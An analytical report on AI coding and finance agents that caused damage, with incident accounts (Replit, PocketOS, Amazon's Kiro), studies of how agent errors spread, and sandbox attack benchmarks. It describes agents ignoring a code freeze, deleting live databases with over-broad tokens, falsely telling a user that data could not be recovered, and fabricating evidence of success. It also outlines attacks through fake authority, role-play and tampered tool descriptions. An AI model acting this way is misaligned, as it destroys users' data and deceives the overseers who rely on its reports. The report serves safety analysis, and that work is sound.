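Replit sells a service for building software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been using it for nine days and had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* mentions a standing instruction in the project's files to make no changes without permission. Replit used one database for previews, tests and live data at the time, and the agent had direct access to it. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran the database command `npm run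 db:push`, and the app lost its records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr does not give the time of the deletion.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable", but the details of the freeze and the agent's false statements come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. According to heise online, the app was a demonstration that contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

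The freeze was only a written instruction to the model. According to SaaStr, a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit's platform at the time. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and restricting the agent to the development databases by default, so protecting live data no longer depended on the model following an instruction.

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, lost its database on April 24, 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that nobody had asked for a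 deletion. The agent found an access token, a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including some restricted to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, mainly limit where a token works, so one that could manage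 the live system's domains might still have been able to delete its storage.

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, and anyone who relied on the first reports would have counted the loss as permanent. Railway's ordinary backups had disappeared with the volume, and he had restored a three-month-old copy. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and reports that Railway recovered all the customer's data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) attributes the news of the recovery to both Crane and Railway.

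The rental companies had already faced disruption before the recovery. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

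Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately and could not be reversed. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the same delay for programs. Customers can now undo a deletion whatever an agent does with its token, but only if they notice the loss within two days.

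In another case from early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the training site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a new website on infrastructure that the site's course platform also used. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent mistakenly created duplicates and, while trying to delete them, deleted the site's entire live database. AWS restored the data within about a day.

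In July 2026, a developer lost the database of a personal website after an AI agent ran a destructive command that looked harmless. The developer had connected the agent, Claude Opus 5, directly to the live database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes broad instructions that allowed the agent to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, and ran `prisma migrate diff`.

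The command compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma may use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the instructions did not mention them.

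An approval gate that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let this command through, because only one of its arguments made it dangerous. To catch it, the gate would have needed the live database's address and a rule against using that address for the shadow database. A database login without permission to remove tables would also have prevented the damage, without anyone having to foresee this particular mistake.

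Antipov reports that the site was gone within ten minutes. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done, so the detection delay was short. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. There is less evidence for this case than for Replit or PocketOS, because it all comes from the developer's own Reddit post and the record includes no statement from any company involved. One of the three reports in the database entry dates the incident to early August, but Antipov had already written about it on July 30.

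### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes to a live system the previous December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS had given the agent the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and the change did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required. Amazon rejects the description of the outage as an AI failure. The Decoder's summary does not include the engineers' instruction or the steps of the recovery.

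Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless a user changes the setting. The newspaper's sources described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

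Both sides agree that somebody's role had overly broad permissions, which is the most useful fact in this case. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" and does not address the 13 hours or the deletion, so those details come only from unnamed employees. The Decoder argues that Amazon's explanation is hard to reconcile with its later decision to require peer review for production access. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a company would reasonably add peer review after a human error too.

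Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A role that lets an agent delete an environment also lets a person delete it, but an engineer with that role might not have chosen deletion as the remedy. The behaviour of the person or agent holding a permission affects how often mistakes happen. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to compare error rates for similar changes made with and without agents.

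The argument resumed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times*, had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the reference before the meeting the documents were prepared for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders have little hope of sorting Amazon's outages by cause, since the company's own documents changed on this point.

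### Causes the cases share

Four weaknesses recur across the incidents. The first is excess permission, where an agent or program can do more than its task requires. The second is a confused environment, where test and live systems share resources or one can be mistaken for the other. The third is backups within reach, where the same action can destroy both the original and its backups. The fourth is late detection, where nobody responds in time to limit the damage.

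| Case | Excess permission | Confused environment | Backups within reach | Late detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No, but no working limit on trades | No, though test data caused the 2011 loss | Does not apply to trades | Yes: 97 emails unheeded |
| AWS, 2025 | No | No | Not reported | No: cause found in 50 minutes |
| Replit, 2025 | Yes | Yes: one database for everything | No | Unclear |
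| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes: account-wide token | Probably | Yes, except those at another site | No, but deletion took nine seconds |
| Opus 5, 2026 | Yes | Yes: live database used as disposable | Unclear: backups restored part | No: agent reported it in minutes |
| Kiro, 2025 | Yes, by Amazon's account too | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

All four agent cases, but neither case of conventional automation, involved excess permission. Knight's router needed to trade and AWS's Enactors needed to change addresses, so narrower credentials would not have prevented either failure. Those systems needed better invariants and limits. The agents had general access to a database, a hosting account or a cloud environment, although most of their work needed much less. In Clark and Wilson's terms, they could change the data without using a fixed set of permitted procedures.

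Faster detection would have saved Knight a great deal of money, but it would have done little for PocketOS. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had finished early in that interval. For single destructive commands, the useful controls act before the commit or delay it. For errors that accumulate, as Knight's did, how quickly someone stops the program matters more.

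PocketOS recovered its recent data because Railway kept copies that the agent's request did not destroy. Lemkin recovered his because a rollback worked, although the agent had said it would not. Neither customer had verified beforehand that a recent copy would survive a deletion, so these recoveries are poor evidence that other companies would recover their data after a similar deletion.

### What case reports cannot settle

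Case reports do not yield a failure rate. Suppose that the public knows of $k$ incidents, that people report a fraction $f$ of those that occur, and that agents with access to live systems have carried out $N$ tasks. The rate is then

$$\frac{k}{fN}.$$

With ten known incidents and complete reporting, the rate would be one in a thousand if $N$ were 10,000 and one in ten million if $N$ were 100 million. Neither $f$ nor $N$ is known, and longer lists of incidents do not solve this. A software vendor has counted 188 cases, but someone would have to trace each one to a first-hand account and remove duplicates before even $k$ was reliable. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), but such a list includes only what the company detects and chooses to disclose.

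Comparisons between models based on such reports are also unreliable. The developer who lost a database to Opus 5 said that older, weaker models had never done this on the same project. The newer model may take more risks, the developer may have given it more access, or the difference may be chance.

Dramatic cases also get more attention. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. In September 2026 the press reported 48,000 deleted files, and in October a deleted television season. An agent that asked a clerk about a suspicious invoice and waited for an answer would not have made the news. The people who describe these incidents often have a stake in them. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway and Amazon sell the services whose safety was in question. The most dependable facts are those that a party concedes against its own interest, such as Railway's admission that its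 interface permitted an immediate, irreversible deletion.

Readers should be especially cautious about an agent's explanation of its own behaviour. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession, but a language model generates such an answer the way it generates any other text, from the conversation so far. The explanation may be correct, and the staging task makes it plausible, but the answer alone cannot confirm it, so the table lists a confused environment at PocketOS as only probable. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and it also gave Lemkin false information about whether he could recover his data. Command logs, a token's permissions and the state of the database are much better evidence, because investigators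 can check them without asking the model.

The agent incidents also cover only part of the subject. All of them are deletions, and none is a wrong payment or a mistaken trade, so the largest financial loss from an error among these cases comes from software written years before language models. Agents may make fewer payment and trading mistakes, have less access to money, or make these mistakes where nobody has looked. People notice a missing database within minutes, but if an agent enters a slightly wrong exchange rate on a few hundred invoices, the books still balance, and anyone who would report the error may never see it.

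## Recorded runs: where errors enter and how they spread

The full log of an agent's run, which researchers call a trajectory, contains what the model read, wrote and requested. A reader can use it to find errors that nobody noticed at the time and count the steps before they were discovered. For example, a slightly wrong exchange rate may never lead to an incident report, but the trajectory can still show where the wrong figure came from.

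### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues, whose specification $S$ was used to describe the double payment of invoice 1047, also studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task and exchange messages. Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions, and the other seven come from MAD, a mixed collection.

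For each run, the study produced an "episode record" with 38 fields. The record starts at the origin, which is the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and follows the false information through each reuse to the step where the failure appeared. It also notes any evidence against the error, any warning, the response, and the safeguards that could have caught it. Each origin belongs to one of eight phases of work:

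| Phase | What happens | Runs with their origin here |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and authorise | Someone sets the goal, limits and permissions | 13 |
| Deliberate | The agent chooses or revises a plan | 24 |
| Execute | The agent issues a tool call or other operation | 34 |
| Observe | The agent interprets a result | 10 |
| Verify | The agent judges whether the work is valid or complete | 9 |
| Recover | The agent retries, restores a state or hands over control | 4 |
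| Finish | The agent delivers a result | 1 |
| Audit | Someone reviews the run | 0 |

The record also lists which kind of state the fault corrupted first. In 71 runs it was the agents' own goals, plans, notes and beliefs. It was messages or shared memory in 11, the interface to a tool in 10, outside files or services in two, and the model or its hardware in one. The sixth kind, human approvals and policies, had no cases because no humans took part.

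Most of these failures therefore began with a wrong belief or plan. In 40 runs, an agent made a bad choice despite having adequate information. In 25, it made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. Some agents passed a placeholder like `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, which then reported success. Permission or format checks will often miss errors like these.

In the Who&When runs, the error originated a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. Many of the runs were short, so this gap was typically only five or six steps, though the longest was 126. People had already labelled the "decisive" step in each run. In 37 of the 88, Wang and colleagues place the origin earlier, usually because a plan or fact sheet contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on.

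In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs. A response, usually a retry or a new plan, followed in 34 runs, but none fully removed the bad state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the error, so the same loop returned in a different form.

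Successful repairs are absent partly because of how the runs were chosen. Wang and colleagues read only failed runs, and each record follows an error whose consequences lasted to the end of the run. A response that removed the bad state would usually have saved the run and so kept it out of the sample. The 88% figure has the same problem, because agents may quite often act on contrary evidence and succeed when they do, and the sample would omit those runs.

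The result about restoring earlier states depends less on this. Restoring an agent's own state to just before the error's origin would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the errors, and a task contract fixed at the start could have addressed 67%. These percentages are judgments based on the logs, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

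A language model, Claude, made those judgments and all the other annotations. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators using the same protocol, although the error origins Claude identified fell within one step of the human "decisive" label in 59% of the Who&When runs. They also left out seven very long logs, which might have been the most informative about long operation. None of the runs changed a shared or third-party system, so the study can show how a false belief persists in a team of agents, but not how often it leads to a wrong payment.

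A text search of all 184 Who&When runs, which did not depend on Claude's reading, found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attribute the failure to one of the other agents in 21 of them. A company investigating a wrong ledger entry could make the same mistake if its log does not distinguish the agent's output from the harness's.

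### Errors that agents recover from

Measuring how often agents recover requires successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents, of which 610 succeeded. Seven models, each in three harnesses, attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents work through a command line inside isolated containers. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run and settled the labels.

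Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successes and failures (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. Harder tasks may account for some of this difference, because their error messages may be harder to interpret.

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. Half had made the decisive error by step 7, and half had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of a problem came at around step 16. In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory and discovered the problem at step 23, when the version-control program reported that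 there was no repository.

Of the failed runs, 82% continued for some time after they could no longer recover. In 26%, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually after that point. An operator who relies on the agent to report problems may therefore learn of them late.

Zhao and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, having a second model read the log as it grows. Its alarms about lost runs were right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18% of lost runs when it knew just the task's name and 29% when it also had the requirements, since some errors are visible only to a reader who knows what the agent should have done. It flagged fewer than 9% of lost runs before they were lost.

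The origin of an error is also hard to find afterwards. When the automated diagnosis tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) picks the wrong step, the pick is too late 81% of the time, by 14.5 steps on average. Restoring to a point chosen from such a diagnosis would often keep the original error. *AgentRx* (2026) addresses a related difficulty in labelling. Its annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later repaired, and then chose the earliest one from which it never recovered.

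The models in the Terminal-Bench study date from 2025 and passed 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and harness. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer of these errors. The study cannot show whether they also detect their remaining errors sooner.

### Spread between agents and through shared data

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors travel between agents by introducing faults into their messages. The researchers delayed or dropped some messages, and replaced or partly removed the content of others. The agents worked on 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair, in more than 29,000 runs.

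When a worker's final evidence never arrived, the workflow always gave an immediate sign of trouble. When part of the evidence was missing, 76% of the resulting failures were silent, because the next agent could still read the message and accepted it. Across all types of fault, 21% of failures were silent. Some of these failures had the correct final answer and failed only because the required evidence was missing, so the figure does not measure how often agents reach wrong conclusions. An agent that pays an invoice for the correct amount without the delivery record may still be making an unauthorised payment.

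Teams arranged in a single chain or under one supervisor succeeded in about 3% of the runs with faults, compared with 53% for teams that had a second route from the worker to the final decision. The second route carried a copy of the evidence that the researchers had not tampered with, so the result supports keeping an independent copy more than any particular way of organising a team. A second copy would not help if both copies came from the same wrong database entry.

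Reading the source again also helped. In 110 web-administration runs, Zhou and colleagues discarded a message containing the result of an agent's query. A later query returned a table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which no later query returned a table all failed. The equivalent for a payment agent is to reread the ledger immediately before the commit instead of relying on another agent's summary.

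A second agent can also make matters worse. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents saw each other's answers, and some groups suppressed a correct minority answer. This sample, too, includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. The findings suggest that a reviewing agent should examine the evidence before it sees the first agent's conclusion.

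Memory lets an error outlast the run that produced it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. A summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. A saved credential can keep working after the user meant it to lapse, and the contents of a deleted record can survive in a summary of it. The survey finds that researchers have paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it.

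In an experiment on spread through shared files, cited by Wang and colleagues, hostile content reached 60–80% of the agents over up to eight handoffs. An attacker designs such content to spread, so an accidental error might reach fewer agents. But a wrong exchange rate in a shared table would spread even if no agent passed it on, because billing and reporting programs also read the table.

### Illustrative arithmetic

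Three simple calculations show why small error rates can matter. The numbers in them are invented.

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and each is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that every step is correct is $p^n$. For 100 steps at 99% accuracy,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Almost two runs in three would contain an error. To complete 100 steps without an error in 99% of runs, the agent would need to be right about 99.99% of the time at each step.

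The second calculation concerns detection delay. If an agent writes $r$ records a second, a share $e$ of them are wrong, and $d$ seconds pass before someone stops it, the expected number of wrong records is

$$W \approx r \times e \times d = 2 \times 0.005 \times 600 = 6.$$

Halving the delay helps as much as halving the error share. Speed matters just as much. Knight Capital's router averaged almost 1,500 trades a second.

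Other programs may then use the wrong records. If each bad record corrupts $k$ others, each of those corrupts $k$ more, and this continues for $h$ hops, the total is

$$W(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^h).$$

If each new wrong record leads to three more at the next hop, the six wrong records become $6 \times (1 + 3 + 9) = 6 \times 13 = 78$ after two hops. A third hop would bring the total to 240. A longer delay can therefore increase the total in two ways, because the agent writes more wrong records and each has more time to spread.

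Real errors are correlated. An agent that misreads a currency code may get every invoice in one batch wrong and make no mistakes in the other batches. In the second calculation, the agent writes 1,200 records in ten minutes. An average of six wrong records could mean about six in every ten-minute period, or all 1,200 in one period out of 200 and none in the rest. A company that had planned to correct six entries by hand would be unprepared for the second pattern. Clustering also means that $p^n$ underestimates the share of runs without errors. If one run in 100 is wrong at every step and the others are perfect, accuracy per step is still 99%, but 99% of runs contain no error.

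An error can also make the next one more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This is weak evidence on its own, because difficult files would produce the same pattern. They also cite an experiment that gave models the right knowledge and plan but put errors into their earlier outputs. Later accuracy fell, and difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

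The formula $p^n$ also predicts that longer runs fail more often, and in raw data they do. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 9,374 coding runs, found that longer runs fail less often after controlling for task difficulty, according to Zhao and colleagues. Some of the extra steps are checks that let agents correct themselves.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of correction with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, only about 10% of all runs get through 100 steps without failing. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the share rises to about 60%. These numbers are invented too, but they are consistent with the Terminal-Bench finding that most successful runs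 contain repaired errors.

The third calculation's result of 78 could be too high, because several branches may lead to the same record and a program may reject a bad value before using it. It could also be too low, because stopping the agent does not stop the programs that read its data. The AWS disruption similarly lasted for hours after the directory entry was repaired. When measuring how errors spread, the relevant delay ends when the last program reading the agent's data stops using the bad values.

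### Why a long time horizon is not enough

Agents can complete much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software, now double about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had estimated seven months for 2019 to 2025.

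A 27-hour horizon means the model fails about half the tasks of that length. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon considerably. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures given in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong.

Those two numbers allow a rough test of the compounding model. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, the horizon at success rate $s$ would be

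$$h_s = h_{50} \times \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The constant-risk model gives 44 minutes for GPT-5 at 80% success, well above the measured 25, so it was too optimistic. Applied to a 27-hour horizon, it gives about 23 minutes at 99% success. That figure is illustrative, not measured, but even 99% would be a poor standard for an agent that pays thousands of invoices.

A more favourable reading of the 50% is that a model reliably completes half of the tasks at a given length and reliably fails the other half. A company that could tell the two apart could give the agent only the tasks it completes reliably. METR's headline number averages over different tasks, so it does not show how far this is possible.

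The horizon's length is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

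Everyday work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated those horizons by converting scores from a different index, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a gap this large is a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of time an agent can safely work alone.

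An agent in a payments department also needs a measurement other than time horizon, because it may do thousands of five-minute tasks and never one that takes 27 hours. Its operator needs to know what share of its changes are wrong, whether the errors cluster, and how soon anyone notices them. Time-horizon scoring treats stopping to ask for help as a failure, the same as paying the wrong supplier.

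## Controlled tests of agents in simulated banks, markets and cloud systems

To measure what share of an agent's changes are wrong, testers have to compare them with a known right answer. Few companies would let an agent make test changes to their own ledgers or servers, so researchers build copies for agents to work on.

### How a test with executable state works

Controlled tests run the agent in a sandbox, a working copy of a system that holds invented data and is cut off from the outside world. A sandbox bank might contain customers, balances and loan applications, along with tools for reading and changing them. The tester loads a fixed starting state, gives the agent a task and lets it call the tools. A transfer changes the balances in the sandbox, and later queries return the new figures. When the agent stops, a program called a checker compares the accounts with what the task and the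 rules allowed. The tester can then restore the starting state and give the same task to another model.

The checker inspects the accounts because agents sometimes fabricate evidence of success, as some did in the Terminal-Bench runs. But checking only the final state misses violations the agent later corrected, such as briefly running too few copies of the checkout program, so a thorough checker also examines the record of tool calls and the intermediate states.

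Checkers can also be wrong. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) confirm before using each task that its checker passes a known good repair and fails a run in which nobody does anything. They also set other agents to look for ways to cheat, citing SWE-Marathon, a coding test in which 10.2% of runs bypassed the checker.

### Attacks on simulated banks and brokers

The two financial sandboxes described here mainly test agents against attackers, so their failure rates measure how easily an attacker can mislead an agent, not how often an agent makes mistakes on its own.

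*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 31 scenarios based on real regulatory cases. They cover lending, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering checks and risk management, with tasks such as reviewing a cross-border payment or approving a personal loan. Each scenario has a database that the agent can change, permission checks, an audit log, and three to five planted weaknesses through which the agent might, for example, approve a fraudulent application or hide a violation from the log. The team wrote eight attacks for each of the 107 weaknesses, 856 in all. Some attackers claim to be a senior official or plead an emergency. Others ask the agent to play a role in which the rules do not apply, or present a forbidden payment as a test transaction.

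FinVault's definition of a successful attack goes beyond the final state. For a weakness $v$ with a set of conditions $\mathcal{C}_v$, the checker computes

$$f_v(s,a,h) = \bigvee_{c \in \mathcal{C}_v} \big( f_t(a,c) \wedge f_s(s,c) \wedge f_c(h,c) \big).$$

The attack succeeds if, for at least one condition $c$, the tool's arguments ($f_t$) and the change of state ($f_s$) both break the condition, and the conversation meets the criteria for that weakness ($f_c$). Requiring all three avoids counting an agent that only talks about a forbidden payment, though it could also miss a bad change that happens in an unexpected way.

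The ten models that Yang and colleagues tested are all old by now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one of the eight attacks exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

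The Claude models rank differently in the two columns. Haiku resisted slightly more of the individual attacks, but an attacker who could try all eight would have exploited more of its weaknesses. The second column matters more for a bank whose customers can open a new conversation whenever they like.

About 12% of the weaknesses involve leaking information, which does not alter financial records. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack success rate counts a leaked address the same as a fraudulent loan. They attribute the Claude models' low rates partly to caution. In conversations that reached the ten-turn limit, these models tended to ask for clarification instead of acting. This may be safe termination or unhelpfulness, and distinguishing the two would require completion rates on ordinary requests. FinVault includes 107 legitimate requests, but the team used them to measure false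 alarms by separate guard models. LLaMA Guard 4, the guard that caught the most attacks, detected 61% of them and flagged 30% of the legitimate requests.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built copies of more than 50 services, including the payment company PayPal and the broker Robinhood. In one part of the finance test, the user tries to get the agent to commit fraud. The researchers ran 200 of these attacks on each agent and read the logs of the failed ones, where the agent had stopped or refused. In many of them, the agent had already carried out part of the fraud. An agent running GPT-5.2 placed six trades in a scheme to inflate a share price, then halted with a safety disclaimer. In another run, it placed four manipulative trades and sent a misleading email before rejecting the task.

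Their percentages convert into counts out of 200:

| Model | Attack fully succeeded | Attack failed, but the agent took harmful actions first | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 103 | 25 | 128 (64%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 53 | 114 (57%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 10 | 18 (9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 13 (6.5%) |

There were 61 successful attacks with GPT-5.4 and 103 with GPT-5.2, a large improvement. Most of that improvement disappears if we count every run with a harmful action, assuming that each successful attack involved at least one. GPT-5.4 abandoned more of the frauds, but often only after carrying out part of them. The last column is therefore the relevant one for anyone who has to repair the accounts afterwards.

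OpenAI's own harness, in which the GPT models ran, may be part of the cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that it encourages agents to send several tool calls in one batch before considering what each will do. In the platform's legal tasks, GPT-5.2 took harmful actions in 22% of failed attacks when it ran in OpenAI's harness, and in none when it ran in OpenClaw, a harness from another developer.

In the other part of the test, the user is honest and the attacker tampers with something the agent reads. For example, the altered description of a trading tool might state that quantities are in lots of ten shares, so that an order for 12 shares becomes an order for 120. Attacks that inflated a quantity succeeded in 41% of attempts, averaged over nine combinations of model and harness, while attempts to make the agent sell an entire portfolio succeeded in 3%. A filter that looks for dangerous kinds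 of action will not catch an inflated quantity, because the agent was going to place an order anyway and only one argument was wrong. Comparing each order with the user's original instruction could catch it, much as Knight Capital needed to compare child orders with their parent orders.

These percentages do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because Chen and colleagues refined their attacks against an older model, GPT-5.1, and kept the ones that worked. Their results on ordinary finance tasks, with no attacker, are closer to what an operator needs. GPT-5.2 completed 97.7% of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 97.1% and GPT-5.4 96.6%. The models failed about 2–3% of the tasks, but an unsent email lowers the score as much as a mistaken trade.

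### Trading agents in one market

A trading agent can do harm even when its own account is in good order, because its orders move the price that everyone else sees. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, list six properties that make an agent's failures damaging: its actions cannot be undone, it reads material written by outsiders, harm occurs faster than anyone can review it, other participants react to what it does, its errors look like normal variation, and only the model itself can prevent a bad action. Of the seven fields they rate, only trading scores high on all six. The ratings are their own judgment, but the comparison with payments is useful because a card network applies transaction limits and fraud scoring to every payer, human or agent, so a deceived agent still faces controls that it cannot bypass through persuasion.

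Fifteen published designs for trading agents mostly lack controls that work independently of the model. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and TradingAgents, the most widely used design, takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. Seven of the designs come with code, but none of it enforces a loss limit or position cap outside the model. The code also cannot place real orders, so the missing controls become dangerous only when somebody connects it to a brokerage account.

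To find out what the gap costs, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade. They showed each model 108 market situations, three times each. The model held 300 shares in a company and had to buy, sell or hold. In half the situations, it read an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6-luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

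Without the report, nobody was deceiving the agents, and the models behaved quite differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had just dropped by 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

The researchers also replayed real hoaxes, including the 2013 tweet from the hacked Associated Press account about explosions at the White House. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and it identified the hoax in many of its other replies. It sold in 96% of cases when the tweet said "the President" instead. A test built from famous incidents can make a model look more careful than it is.

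They then put hundreds of simulated agents, which traded with the frequencies they had measured, into a simulated market for a single share worth $100. The price changes each second by

$$\Delta p_t = \lambda_t F_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

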